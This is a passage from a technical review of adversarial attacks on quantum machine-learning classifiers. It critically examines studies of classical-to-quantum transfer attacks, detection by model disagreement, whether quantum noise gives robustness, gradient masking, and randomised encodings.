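The same ε also allows a different amount of total change under each encoding. An attacker who can change 512 numbers by ε each can move the input about 7.5 times as far, in Euclidean distance, as one who can change only nine. The angle-encoded models are harder to attack partly because they have fewer inputs, but this also lowers their accuracy on clean images, since nine principal components capture only about half the variation in MNIST digits. A fair comparison of encodings would give both models the same compressed data, or limit both attackers to the same amount of change in the original pixels.

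Unlike Dowling and colleagues' set-up, the SoK's angle-encoded models also load the data repeatedly, between the trainable layers. In an amplitude-encoded circuit that loads the data once, extra layers cannot push two inputs further apart. On MNIST under FGSM at ε = 0.01, the 2-layer and 50-layer amplitude models kept almost the same share of their accuracy, 29.8% and 29.5%. Depth mattered more at larger values of ε and on the malware data.

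Loading the data repeatedly removes this limit. If ε applies to the nine rotation angles, the first loading moves the state by at most about 3ε in 1-norm. Each later loading can add up to 9ε, because the qubits may already be entangled in a way that makes them more sensitive to rotation. For ε = 0.01, the total is at most 0.12 with two loadings. With 50, the bound reaches the maximum of 2, so Theorem 1 gives no protection. These are worst cases, and the real models lost accuracy much more slowly. Still, at ε = 0.01 the 50-layer angle models kept a smaller share of their accuracy than the 2-layer ones on both datasets, which would be expected if they had learned to use the extra loadings to separate similar inputs.

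## Whether attacks transfer between classical and quantum models

Most of the attacks described so far need the gradient of the quantum classifier, which an attacker can compute only by knowing the circuit or running it. A transfer attack instead computes adversarial examples on a substitute model. If examples computed on an ordinary neural network also fool quantum classifiers, anyone with a laptop can attack one without seeing its circuit or owning a quantum computer. If they don't, quantum classifiers have some protection while quantum computers are scarce.

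The attacker needs training data similar to the target model's. Nowmi and colleagues point out that an attacker who can only submit inputs can build such a dataset by recording the target's answers, then train a substitute model to reproduce them.

### Shared fragile features

*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman, 2026) starts from an explanation of why attacks transfer between classical networks. A feature is any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. Some features are robust, such as the overall shape of a digit. Others are fragile, such as a faint correlation across hundreds of pixels that a small change can reverse. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, so different networks trained on the same data tend to pick up the same fragile features. A perturbation that reverses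 one of these features misleads every network that relies on it.

An attack can transfer even when the features the two models share match only loosely. Suppose the substitute and the target both add up 784 pixel values with weights of +w or −w, like the simple model in the first section, and their weights have the same sign on 60% of the pixels. An attack computed on the substitute moves the target's total by about 157εw, compared with 28εw for random changes and 784εw for a direct attack.

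Agreement between two such models is symmetric, so an attack made on either one moves the other's total by the same amount. Whether the label flips also depends on how far the total was from the threshold. If one model has much larger margins than the other, attacks made on it will fool the other model, but not the reverse. Transfer can therefore be one-way between two classical models of the simplest kind.

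### Attacks made on classical networks

Lu, Duan and Deng tested transfer in the same 2020 study as their white-box attacks. The target, a quantum classifier for the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, labelled 92% of clean test images correctly. They trained two classical substitutes on the same digits. One was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and the other was a feedforward network, which connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. They attacked these with FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of BIM in which each step also follows the direction of earlier steps. Every attack reduced the substitute's accuracy to 1% or less. The table gives the quantum classifier's accuracy on the same altered images.

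| Attack | Made on the convolutional network | Made on the feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 66.4% | 68.1% |
| MIM | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 51.6% | 56.8% |

The quantum classifier's accuracy fell by 24 to 40 percentage points. Lu, Duan and Deng found this drop surprisingly large for models with such different structures, though they suspected that attacks transfer better between two classical networks. They did not measure transfer between classical networks, so their study cannot show whether the quantum classifier was harder to fool than a second classical network would have been.

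The attacks also made large changes to the images. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a typical amplitude-encoded digit, even an unrelated pattern of that size would lower the fidelity to roughly 0.55. Lu, Duan and Deng didn't test random changes of the same size on this classifier, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the size of the change alone. The budgets for BIM and MIM are unclear (the paper gives both ten and fifty as the number of BIM steps), so we can't tell from the table which method transfers best.

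### Transfer in one direction only

West, who also led the 2023 review, Erfani and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about quantum classifiers in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (2022). They simulated noiseless amplitude-encoded classifiers on full-sized images. Ten qubits were enough to sort MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures into ten classes each. With twelve qubits, they classified CIFAR photographs as ships or trucks, and celebrity photographs by whether the person has black hair. They compared these classifiers with a convolutional network and with ResNet-18, a widely used deeper network. The table shows each model's size and its accuracy on 250 clean images from each collection.

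| Model | Adjustable parameters | Digits | Clothing | Ships or trucks | Black hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | About 1 million | 100% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-18 | About 10 million | 99.2% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 78.8% |
| Quantum, 200 layers | 6,000 to 7,200 | 83.2% | 74.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Quantum, 500 layers | 15,000 to 18,000 | 91.6% | 74.0% | 81.2% | 78.0% |

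The researchers attacked the convolutional network and the 200-layer quantum classifier with full knowledge of each, then tested the altered images on the other models. PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, all produced the same pattern. Each attacked model quickly lost accuracy. Attacks on the convolutional network also fooled ResNet-18, but the quantum classifier kept reasonable accuracy even at budgets above 0.2. Attacks on the quantum classifier fooled both classical networks. They also transferred to the 500-layer quantum classifier, though less well than attacks transfer between classical networks. *Classical Autoencoder Distillation of Quantum Adversarial Manipulations* (2025) also reports that attacks computed on a 100-layer quantum classifier lower accuracy in a black-box setting.

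West and colleagues looked for the reason in the perturbations. Those computed on the classical networks looked like fine-grained noise, while those computed on the quantum classifier often made changes that a person could understand, such as filling the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers, adding sleeves to a T-shirt or lightening someone's hair. The researchers concluded that the quantum classifiers had learned different and more meaningful features. Attacks on the fragile features of classical networks would then fail against the quantum classifiers, while a meaningful change would mislead any model. The researchers suggest a new category of "classically intractable features", which only an attacker with a quantum model could target, and see a possible quantum advantage in robustness.

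This reading fits their data, and they openly report that white-box attacks succeed. It would also matter for a realistic attacker, one who has no quantum computer and doesn't know the circuit. But the comparison doesn't rule out explanations that have nothing to do with quantum mechanics.

### Were the models comparable?

The classical networks had between 50 and 1,700 times as many adjustable parameters as the quantum ones. West and colleagues count this in the quantum classifiers' favour, because those models came fairly close in accuracy with far fewer resources. But it confounds a test of robustness, because a small model, quantum or classical, may be unable to learn the fine-grained patterns that the large networks exploit. Differences in clean accuracy also confound the comparison. On clothing, the quantum classifiers got 26% of clean images wrong, compared with 7% for the convolutional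 network, and a classifier that misses informative details will also miss changes to them. The black-hair task gives the fairest comparison in this respect, since the accuracies there lie within five points of one another.

The same pixel budget affected the models differently. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker who chooses the best pattern can change an output for an amplitude-encoded digit by up to 0.6. A pattern unrelated to the quantum classifier's gradient typically changes the output by only about 0.02, because nearly all of the 784 directions have little effect on it. Noise-like perturbations would therefore fail against any model of this kind whose gradient consisted mainly of broad shapes.

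West and colleagues did not measure how steeply each model's output changes with its input. If the classical networks were much more sensitive, attacks from any source would easily fool them, and the transfer would look one-way even if all the models shared some features. The researchers also acknowledge that an attack that adds sleeves to a T-shirt can eventually turn it into a different garment, but the accuracy figures still count the original label as correct. At large budgets, some of the classical networks' "errors" on transferred attacks may therefore be reasonable answers.

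West and colleagues note that adversarially trained classical networks also show meaningful perturbations, similar to those of quantum models. When they adversarially trained their own convolutional network, its perturbations showed hints of the same structure, and the network remained highly accurate against attacks made on the quantum classifier.

The classifiers in this study had no features that classical computers cannot handle, because each output is a quadratic form that a classical program can compute just as well. West and colleagues expect the difference to grow with larger quantum classifiers, but amplitude encoding is so compact that this may take a long time for images. A 12-megapixel colour photograph fits into 26 qubits, which a good laptop can simulate. An attacker who knew the circuit would need a quantum computer only if the circuit used many more qubits or a different encoding.

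### Different is not the same as robust

When an attack transfers poorly, the attacker used the wrong substitute model, and other small perturbations may still fool the target. For example, if one classifier reads only the left half of each image and another reads only the right half, an attack on either has no effect on the other, but an attacker who knows which half to change can fool both.

*A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* (2026) reports that its quantum network lost accuracy under white-box FGSM, but that attacks made on a classical network had little effect on it when it classified MNIST digits. The paper attributes the weak transfer to differences between the two models' decision boundaries, so an attacker could look for a substitute model whose boundaries are closer to the quantum network's.

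### Classical substitutes with the right form

For many quantum classifiers, a better substitute follows from the mathematics. If a circuit loads its data as rotation angles, its output is a Fourier series, a sum of sines and cosines of combinations of the inputs:

f(x) = Σ [ a_ω cos(ω·x) + b_ω sin(ω·x) ].

The encoding determines which frequencies ω can appear, and the trained gates determine the coefficients a_ω and b_ω. The three-qubit classifier from the previous section had the output cos 2x₁ · cos 2x₂ · cos 2x₃, which equals

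¼ [ cos 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + cos 2(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) + cos 2(x₁ − x₂ + x₃) + cos 2(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ].

A classical program with these four cosines is an exact copy, and every attack on it works on the quantum circuit too.

Larger circuits have too many frequencies to list, so a classical surrogate uses a selection of them. For example, a circuit that loads each of 256 pixels three times, without adjustable input weights, has around 10²¹⁶ frequency combinations. More generally, a surrogate fits a classical regression to the same transformed data that the quantum model uses. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (2026) discusses conditions under which a trained circuit stays far from the solution of that regression. A surrogate may therefore fail to reproduce a quantum model, but a transfer attack only requires the two to have enough features in common.

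Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, tested such a surrogate. They made a set of 16 × 16 images with four simple symbols built from horizontal and vertical bars: a minus sign, a plus sign and two shapes with a missing or shortened bar. This made it easy to judge a perturbation, because the sensible way to turn a minus into a plus is to add a vertical bar. They trained four models on 1,000 images:

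| Model | Design | Approximate number of adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload quantum classifier | 8 qubits, 32 layers, each pixel loaded three times with adjustable weights | 1,500 |
| Amplitude quantum classifier | 8 qubits, 32 layers, image loaded once | 770 |
| Convolutional network | One layer of filters | 1,000 |
| Fourier network | 32 learned frequencies | 8,000 |

All four models reached at least 99% accuracy within ten passes through the training data, which made the comparison much fairer in clean accuracy than West and colleagues'. The models were also similar in size, except for the Fourier network.

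PGD attacks with a budget of 0.1 transferred in both directions between the re-upload classifier and the two classical networks. Attacks made on the Fourier network were especially effective, lowering the re-upload classifier's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Attacks hardly transferred in either direction between the amplitude classifier and the other models, although it too was vulnerable to white-box attacks.

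These results are evidence against a general quantum advantage, since one quantum classifier resisted classical attacks and the other did not. They also conflict with the claim that quantum classifiers learn more meaningful features. All the perturbations added roughly the right bar, but those from the quantum models contained more irrelevant noise than those from the classical ones, and the amplitude classifier's were scattered over the whole image. West and colleagues, who also used amplitude encoding, found the opposite. The two studies used different circuits, image sizes and tasks, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

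### Regularisation and training time

Wendlinger and colleagues also tried training the re-upload classifier with regularisation, here a penalty in the loss for large weights on the input pixels. This penalty keeps the output from changing too steeply. They measured steepness with a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input.

| Model | Bound after 20 passes | Bound after 100 passes |
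|---|---|---|
| Re-upload, no regularisation | 73 | 106 |
| Re-upload, weak regularisation | 18 | 20 |
| Re-upload, stronger regularisation | 14 | 12 |
| Fourier network | 25 | – |
| Convolutional network | 20 | – |

Without regularisation, longer training made the classifier more vulnerable to attacks generated on itself and on the Fourier network. Perturbations generated on the classifier also became noisier and less effective against the Fourier network. With regularisation, the classifier was more resistant to attacks generated on the Fourier network, and attacks generated on the classifier transferred better to the Fourier network.

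The regularised classifier thus moved towards the pattern West and colleagues found in 2022, in which attacks transferred out of quantum models more easily than into them. Wendlinger and colleagues produced this shift by making one quantum model smoother, without making it any more quantum. This suggests that the earlier one-way transfer may have come from comparing smooth quantum models with rough classical ones.

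The bounds are only a rough guide. A perturbation of 0.1 on each of 256 pixels has a Euclidean length of 1.6, so even a bound of 12 would allow the outputs to change by about 19, though they cannot differ by more than 2. The researchers used different methods to calculate the bounds for different models. Classifying four symbols is an easy task. The researchers report that the experiments also worked on four classes of MNIST digits, but the perturbations were harder to interpret.

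### When symmetry determines the features

Krumtünger and colleagues have since found classical attacks that do transfer to an amplitude-encoded classifier. The attacker trained a classical substitute on similar data and never queried the quantum model. The quantum circuit samples the image along concentric rings and gives the same label however the image is rotated, within the steps that the sampling allows. It can therefore use only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, such as the average brightness of each ring and correlations between points a fixed angle apart. The attacks transferred despite this restriction, which might be expected to remove many fragile features.

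To find out which quantities the classifier relied on, the researchers altered images in ways that destroyed some and preserved others. For instance, shuffling the pixels around each ring keeps the averages but destroys the correlations, and subtracting the average from each ring does roughly the reverse. The ring averages were the main weakness, although their importance varied a lot between datasets. This makes sense because brightening every pixel on a ring by a small amount shifts the ring's average by that same amount. Blocking the part of the readout that depends on the ring averages made the classifier substantially more resistant to transferred attacks.

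This is stronger evidence for the theory of shared features than comparing pictures of perturbations, because the researchers removed a suspected feature and saw the vulnerability shrink. It also shows that amplitude encoding alone does not stop transfer. A designer could use the same method to make a classical network resistant.

### Approximate state preparation

Loading an arbitrary image into amplitudes takes a very deep circuit. In *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning*, Nakhl, West and Usman (2026) prepare an approximation of the image instead. Their algorithm searches for two-qubit gates that disentangle the desired state step by step until it is close to all zeros, then runs those gates in reverse. The search can stop early. With a target fidelity of 60%, it needed at most about seven rounds, and the resulting circuits used orders of magnitude fewer entangling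 gates than exact preparation. The fidelity was often higher than the target, most commonly around 83% for clothing images. The approximate images look blocky and striped, but a nine-qubit classifier trained on them was only marginally less accurate than one trained on exact images.

Preparing the inputs approximately also helped against transferred attacks. Nakhl and colleagues reprint 2024 results in which PGD attacks made on a convolutional network sharply lowered that network's accuracy on images of digits and clothing. The quantum classifier kept much more of its accuracy with exact inputs, and more still with approximate ones. On an IBM processor, a five-qubit classifier for two simple shapes reached 95% accuracy with approximate inputs and 46%, no better than guessing, with exact ones. Its accuracy on adversarial images was 67%.

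The approximation probably helps because it discards fine detail, including much of the attacker's pattern. The classical network received the exact images, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain it would get from the approximate ones. The method is also deterministic, and Nakhl and colleagues accept that an attacker could in principle account for the approximation when computing perturbations. They leave open whether the benefit would remain against an attacker who knows the encoding or has a quantum device.

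### Tests with matched classical controls

Transfer attacks have little to do with transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one task for another, but Khatun and Usman (2024) deal with both in *Quantum Transfer Learning with Adversarial Robustness for Classification of High-Resolution Image Datasets*. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, froze nearly all of it and fed six of its output numbers into a six-qubit circuit. The comparison model had a classical final stage instead. They attacked both models with white-box FGSM.

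| Dataset | Budget | Classical, clean → attacked | Quantum, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants and bees | 0.1 | 94.7% → 50.6% | 96.1% → 53.9% |
| Ants and bees | 0.3 | 94.7% → 45.8% | 96.1% → 47.5% |
| Road signs | 0.1 | 93.7% → 85.4% | 95.8% → 89.6% |
| Road signs | 1.0 | 93.7% → 58.7% | 95.8% → 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 92.1% → 50.1% | 95.8% → 50.9% |

Khatun and Usman conclude that their quantum model outperforms the classical one, but the two models lost similar amounts of accuracy, and the quantum model lost more on CIFAR-10. The ants-and-bees test set has only about 150 images, so a three-point difference under attack amounts to about five images, which is within the statistical uncertainty. Both models process images through the same frozen network, so they probably share most of its weaknesses.

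Other comparisons also have unequal starting points. *Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision* (2026) reports that classical convolutional networks were more accurate on clean images but lost more accuracy under attack. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) improves on this by matching parameter counts, from about 160 to 1,600, in noiseless simulations. Robustness scores in those simulations were well below the roughly 0.33 that the quantum network had reached on a real processor, and the paper attributes the advantage to the processor's noise rather than to model size.

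*QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough test. It lists three possible reasons why a hybrid of quantum and classical parts might look robust. The quantum processing might really help, in which case the robustness should depend on the circuit. The attacks might be too weak, for example because they can't follow the gradient through the quantum part, in which case the robustness should disappear under better attacks. Or the benefit might come from an added classical ingredient, which should then work just as well in a classical network.

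Their first hybrid added a small quantum circuit and random input noise to a ResNet-18. It did better than the plain network in 94 of 96 comparisons under standard attacks. The researchers then designed 30 attacks specifically for this model, and the advantage shrank to between 2.7 and 7.2 percentage points of robust accuracy. To find the source of the advantage, they removed individual parts of the model and retrained each version several times, since results can differ by a few points between training runs. A classical network trained with the same input noise was equally robust, and no part of the quantum branch had a reproducible effect.

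Mathematical analysis had already raised doubts about the circuit. After the encoding, it only rearranged strings of zeros and ones or changed the phases of their amplitudes. These operations can create entanglement, but they leave the measurement statistics easy to reproduce. For example, one can replace the qubits of the three-qubit classifier with the Fourier series above with three biased coins and check whether the number of ones is odd. In the hybrid, no information about the image reached the circuit, so the quantum branch contributed only randomness.

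Azimi and colleagues then tried a re-upload circuit outside this easily simulated family. It only matched classical replacements of greater capacity, because training had left its contribution close to zero. The two designs don't represent all quantum classifiers, and both circuits supplemented a large classical network rather than performing the whole classification. Still, without retrained controls, the first model's robustness would have appeared to come from quantum processing.

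### Detecting attacks by disagreement

Poor transfer might still help detect attacks, even if it isn't robustness. West and colleagues propose running a classical network and a quantum classifier side by side and raising an alarm when their labels differ. This would catch an attack that fools only one of them.

West and colleagues tested whether disagreement between a classical and a quantum classifier could reveal an attack, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked clothing images, with attacks of various types and strengths. The convolutional network and the 500-layer quantum classifier disagreed on 736 attacked images and 227 clean ones. With ResNet-18 in place of the convolutional network, the figures were 795 and 234. The researchers present the method as a concept and attribute the false alarms on clean images to the quantum classifier's low accuracy. If one model is right 93% of the time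 and the other 74%, they must disagree on at least 19% of clean images.

False alarms at this rate would overwhelm a real system. If one image in a hundred were an attack, 10,000 images would produce about 74 correct alarms and 2,250 false ones. A more accurate quantum classifier would help, but it might also learn more of the features that classical networks use, in which case more attacks would fool both.

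An attacker who knows about the detector can attack both models by adding their losses and following the gradient of the sum. The attack avoids an alarm only if both models give the same wrong label. With two classes, this happens whenever both are fooled. With ten, the attacker can choose a target label and lower both models' loss for it. Gong and Deng's simulated attacks on several quantum classifiers used a similar method. For a ten-qubit circuit, a classical computer can run the whole calculation.

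The one-way transfer that inspired the detector could also help an attacker. Attacks made on the quantum classifier tended to fool the classical networks too, so someone with a copy of the quantum model might not need the classical one.

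## Whether quantum noise protects a classifier

Qubits typically suffer an error once in every 100 to 10,000 operations, according to Razavi-Far and colleagues, while classical hardware errs less than once in a trillion. Engineers try to remove this noise, but it might help protect a classifier, because a random disturbance could drown out a small deliberate one. *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (Du, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020), the best-known version of this idea, proves a robustness guarantee that strengthens as the noise increases. However, a noiseless classifier already has a better guarantee, and the noise studied in the paper removes none of the adversarial examples.

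### A guarantee from differential privacy

Du and colleagues study global depolarising noise, which with probability p replaces the state of the whole register with a completely random one. Applying this noise at several points in the circuit is equivalent to applying it once with a larger p, wherever those points are. For example, ten applications with p = 1% are equivalent to one with p = 9.6%.

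The proof uses differential privacy, a concept from the protection of personal data. An algorithm is differentially private if a small change to its input barely changes the probability of any output, so that the output reveals little about the details of the input. In the quantum version, any two states σ and ρ within trace distance τ and any set S of measurement outcomes must satisfy

P(S | ρ) ≤ e^ε P(S | σ).

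Here ε is the privacy budget, which has nothing to do with the attacker's perturbation budget. (The general definition allows a small additive term as well, which Du and colleagues set to zero.)

For a classifier with two labels, the value of ε follows from two observations. A completely random state gives both labels equally often, so under noise each label has a probability of at least p/2. And moving the input by a trace distance τ changes a noiseless probability by at most τ, hence a noisy one by at most (1 − p)τ. The ratio of the new probability to the old is therefore at most

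e^ε = 1 + 2(1 − p)τ / p.

In the worst case, the attack divides the probability of the predicted label by e^ε and multiplies that of the other label by the same factor. The prediction is safe if the ratio B of the two noisy probabilities was above e^(2ε) to begin with. Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, solve this for the distance:

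τ < p / (2(1 − p)) · (√B − 1).

The formula doesn't include the number of qubits or any property of the circuit. Du and colleagues see this as an advantage over classical networks, because the corresponding classical guarantee depends on how steeply a layer responds to its input, which is hard to calculate for a deep network. But the number of qubits can still affect the guarantee through B. A typical Haar-random state of many qubits has a tiny margin, so B is close to 1 and the guaranteed distance is close to zero. Du and colleagues use this argument to reconcile their result with Liu and Wittek's.

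### Noise leaves the labels unchanged

A completely random state has an output of 0 if the classifier is balanced, as it is when the label comes from measuring one qubit. The noisy output is then

y′ = p · 0 + (1 − p)y = (1 − p)y,

which has the same sign as y for any p below 1. With unlimited shots, the noisy classifier gives every input the same label as the noiseless one. Du and colleagues prove this themselves, to show that the noise does not harm accuracy. But it holds for altered inputs too, so an adversarial example that fools the noiseless classifier also fools the noisy one.

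Noise shrinks the margin and the attacker's influence on the output by the same factor, so an attacker has to move the state by at least |y|/2 with or without noise. The distance guaranteed by the privacy argument can grow with p only because it starts far below this one. The table compares the two distances.

| Noiseless output y | Privacy, p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | From the margin, any p |
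|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.145 | 0.231 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.116 | 0.312 | 0.425 | 0.45 |

The privacy bound never exceeds |y|/2 and approaches that value only when the output is almost pure noise. The bound is weaker because it limits the ratio of two probabilities, whereas the label depends on their difference.

If the classifier isn't balanced, noise can change labels. Du and colleagues also discuss a kernel classifier that chooses the first label when the probability of reading zero on every qubit exceeds one half. Measuring a completely random ten-qubit state gives all zeros once in 1,024 runs on average. An input with a noiseless probability of 0.6 therefore drops to about 0.3 at p = 0.5 and switches class. The noise pushes inputs towards the second label, which protects inputs that already have that label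 but makes the others easier to flip.

### The test on iris flowers

Du and colleagues tested the bound in simulation on measurements of two species of iris. Their classifier had 24 adjustable angles and labelled all 40 test flowers correctly. They then attacked the input for one flower, which the noiseless circuit assigned to the correct species with a probability of 58.9%.

| Noise p | Intended trace distance | Does the bound apply? | Probability before attack | After attack |
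|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Yes | 54.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | No | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | No | 54.5% | 49.4% |

Only the last attack changed the label, which is consistent with the bound. But the noiseless margin predicts the same outcomes. The flower has y = 0.178, so no change below a trace distance of 0.089 can flip it, with or without noise. That covers both of the smaller attacks, including the one for which the privacy bound gives no assurance. The listed results don't include an attack on the noiseless circuit, so they can't show whether noise helped. (The attacks also seem to have overshot. In the first row, undoing the noise gives a drop of 3 percentage points, and a trace distance of 0.02 allows only 2.)

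### Single outcomes and limited shots

Noise limits how far an attacker can shift the probability of a single measurement outcome. If the operator ran the circuit once and accepted the result, an attack of size τ would change the chance of a correct label by at most (1 − p)τ instead of τ. The classifier would also be right less often on clean inputs, because its advantage over guessing would shrink by the same factor of 1 − p.

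Averaging over many shots recovers the label, but the number of shots grows with the noise. The standard error of an average over N shots is about 1/√N, and it has to be well below (1 − p)|y|. The number needed is therefore proportional to

1 / ((1 − p)² y²),

in agreement with the formula that Du and colleagues derive. To read the label of the iris flower at two standard errors, the operator needs about 125 shots without noise, 500 at p = 0.5 and 12,500 at p = 0.9.

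With a fixed number of shots, noise can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose a clean input has y = 0.2, an attack moves it to −0.1, and each label is based on 1,000 shots. Without noise, the classifier almost always labels the clean input correctly and the altered one wrongly. At p = 0.9, its labels are closer to random, so it labels the altered input correctly 38% of the time, but its accuracy on the clean input falls to 74%.

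### Noise on individual qubits

Real noise acts mostly on one or two qubits at a time, so it can shrink some parts of the classifier's output more than others. The output is a sum of contributions from Pauli strings, each involving some of the qubits. If depolarising noise of strength p acts once on every qubit after encoding, the contribution from a string that involves w qubits shrinks by a factor of (1 − p)^w. Suppose a string on one qubit contributes 0.3 and a string on three qubits contributes −0.4, so that y = −0.1. At p = 0.2 the contributions become 0.24 and −0.20, so y becomes positive and the label flips.

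Local noise can move the decision boundary, removing some adversarial examples and creating others. It suppresses contributions to the classifier's output that depend on many qubits at once. This might make the classifier smoother, but it can also remove what the classifier needs to work. Other kinds of noise add a bias. For example, amplitude damping, in which qubits lose energy and decay towards |0⟩, favours one label if it happens just before measurement.

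Nowmi and colleagues applied 1% depolarising noise to the gates of their digit classifiers, which they had trained without noise. With angle encoding, accuracy on clean images fell from 66.0% to 59.2% for two layers, from 83.6% to 23.6% for ten, and from 76.9% to 9.9% for fifty, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The amplitude-encoded models scored about 10% at every depth, probably because loading 512 amplitudes already takes hundreds of gates. Noise also weakened one of their poisoning attacks but did not always weaken another, and they call noise "an asymmetric and unreliable passive defense".

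### Gradient masking

A defence can stop an attack without removing any adversarial examples. In gradient masking, the defence makes the gradients that the attacker follows too small or too erratic to use. An attacker can still exploit the misclassified inputs if they find them another way.

Global depolarising noise masks gradients only from an attacker who has to estimate them from measurements. It multiplies the gradient of y by 1 − p, and FGSM uses only its signs, so with exact gradients the attack is unchanged. With 1,000 shots per circuit and p = 0.99, an attacker who applies the parameter-shift rule to the one-qubit classifier at x = 0.75 gets the wrong sign about a third of the time. But the attacker could use more shots, or simulate the circuit without noise to find the correct sign.

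If a defence makes random choices each time it runs, the gradient from one run may be useless for the next. The standard remedy is to attack the average. For a defence with random choices r, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

E_r [ L(f_r(x + δ), c*) ],

where f_r is the classifier for one particular choice and E_r denotes the average over all choices. In practice, the attacker draws many values of r, computes the gradient for each and follows the mean. For hardware noise this is even easier, because y is already an average over the noise. A simulator that tracks the density matrix computes it exactly, and software can differentiate the result.

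### Attacks that take the noise into account

Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, computed FGSM and PGD attacks through the noisy circuit on seven classification tasks. On three small two-class datasets, including the iris dataset, noise raised accuracy under large attacks, but mostly once accuracy was already near or below 50%. At that point, guessing is more accurate than a classifier that an attacker has thoroughly fooled. Noise gave no significant benefit in classifying digits, whether the task used two digits (1 and 9), four or ten. In a two-class version of CIFAR, noise of 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 56% to 58%, a gain of four images out of 200, and lowered clean accuracy from 82.5% to 79%.

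They also calculated the distance guaranteed by Du and colleagues' bound. For the digits 1 and 9, the average fell from 0.024 at a noise strength of 0.1 to 0.0015 at 0.5 and 0.00006 at 0.9. If the noise had been global, the average should have risen. It probably fell because their noise acts on single qubits, which shrinks the output faster than the bound assumes. They also define noise strength as the chance of a random error on a qubit, so a strength of 0.75 already makes the qubit completely random.

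In *Adversarial Robustness in Fake Quantum Simulators*, Maußner and Reers (2026) ran PGD against a four-qubit re-upload classifier for images of four simple symbols. They simulated the classifier without noise and with noise models from three real devices.

| Noise model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Guadalupe | 96% | 40% |
| Lima | 92% | 26% |
| Jakarta | 96% | 12% |

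Accuracy under attack was lower with every noise model than without noise, so there is no sign that noise protects a classifier. The results don't establish that noise makes a classifier easier to attack either, because the test set had only 50 images, and Maußner and Reers report both 40% and 14% accuracy for an undefended classifier with the Guadalupe noise.

Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial digits with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain their results. One of their one-qubit classifiers kept 90% accuracy under attack in a noiseless simulation and 88% on the ion-trap device. On a three-digit task, accuracy under attack was 82% without noise and 78% in a simulation of the device's noise. They note that bit flips and phase flips on the device make the measured robustness differ from what the depolarising-noise theory predicts, so its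 bound isn't a strict guarantee for that hardware.

### Randomised encodings

Deliberate randomness can protect a classifier better than hardware noise, because the operator can keep it secret and undo it. *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (Gong, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) considers a sender, Alice, who transmits a quantum state to Bob for classification while an attacker, Eve, can tamper with it on the way. Alice scrambles the state with a circuit E, chosen at random from a secret codebook she shares with Bob, and Bob applies the inverse before classifying the state. If nobody tampers, the two operations cancel and accuracy is unaffected. If Eve applies an operation U, the net effect on the state is E†UE, which she can't predict without knowing E.

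Gong and colleagues prove that if the codebook is a unitary 2-design, a set of circuits whose first two statistical moments match those of completely random ones, Eve's gradients average to zero and their variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. For an output between −1 and 1 and ordinary gates, the variance is at most about 2/d, where d = 2ⁿ, so a typical gradient is at most about 0.04 for ten qubits and 0.001 for twenty. The gradient therefore falls as 1/√d, the same rate as the harmful perturbation in Liu and Wittek's result. Gong and colleagues argue that their protection outpaces that vulnerability because 1/d falls faster than 1/√d, but this compares the variance of the gradient, rather than its size, with the size of the perturbation.

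A better argument for the scheme than the one about gradients is that, averaged over a 2-design, any fixed unitary Eve applies has the same effect as global depolarising noise, apart from a negligible correction. If Alice draws a new circuit for every copy she sends, Eve can weaken the output but can't reverse its sign. This protects against tampering in transit, but it relies on a secret. It also does nothing about an image that someone altered before Alice encoded it, because Bob's inverse circuit restores that adversarial example perfectly.

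This defense requires a scrambling circuit and its inverse for every run, each with a number of gates that grows as n², and a secure way to share the choice of circuit. Scrambling small blocks of qubits separately reduces the growth to n but weakens the bound. Simulations with 4 to 14 qubits confirmed that the gradients decay exponentially. They didn't measure the success of attacks, so they don't test whether Eve could succeed by other means.

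In a second scheme, Alice protects the state with a quantum error-correcting code, which spreads each logical qubit over several physical ones. A five-qubit code can repair one faulty qubit in each group of five. If Eve alters 1% of the physical qubits without knowing the groups, two alterations rarely fall in the same group, and Gong and colleagues estimate that about 0.2% of logical qubits are affected. If she knows the groups, she can alter two qubits in each group she targets, so the same 1% corrupts 2.5% of the logical qubits. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a code known to the attacker makes the classifier more vulnerable than no code.

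### Randomised smoothing

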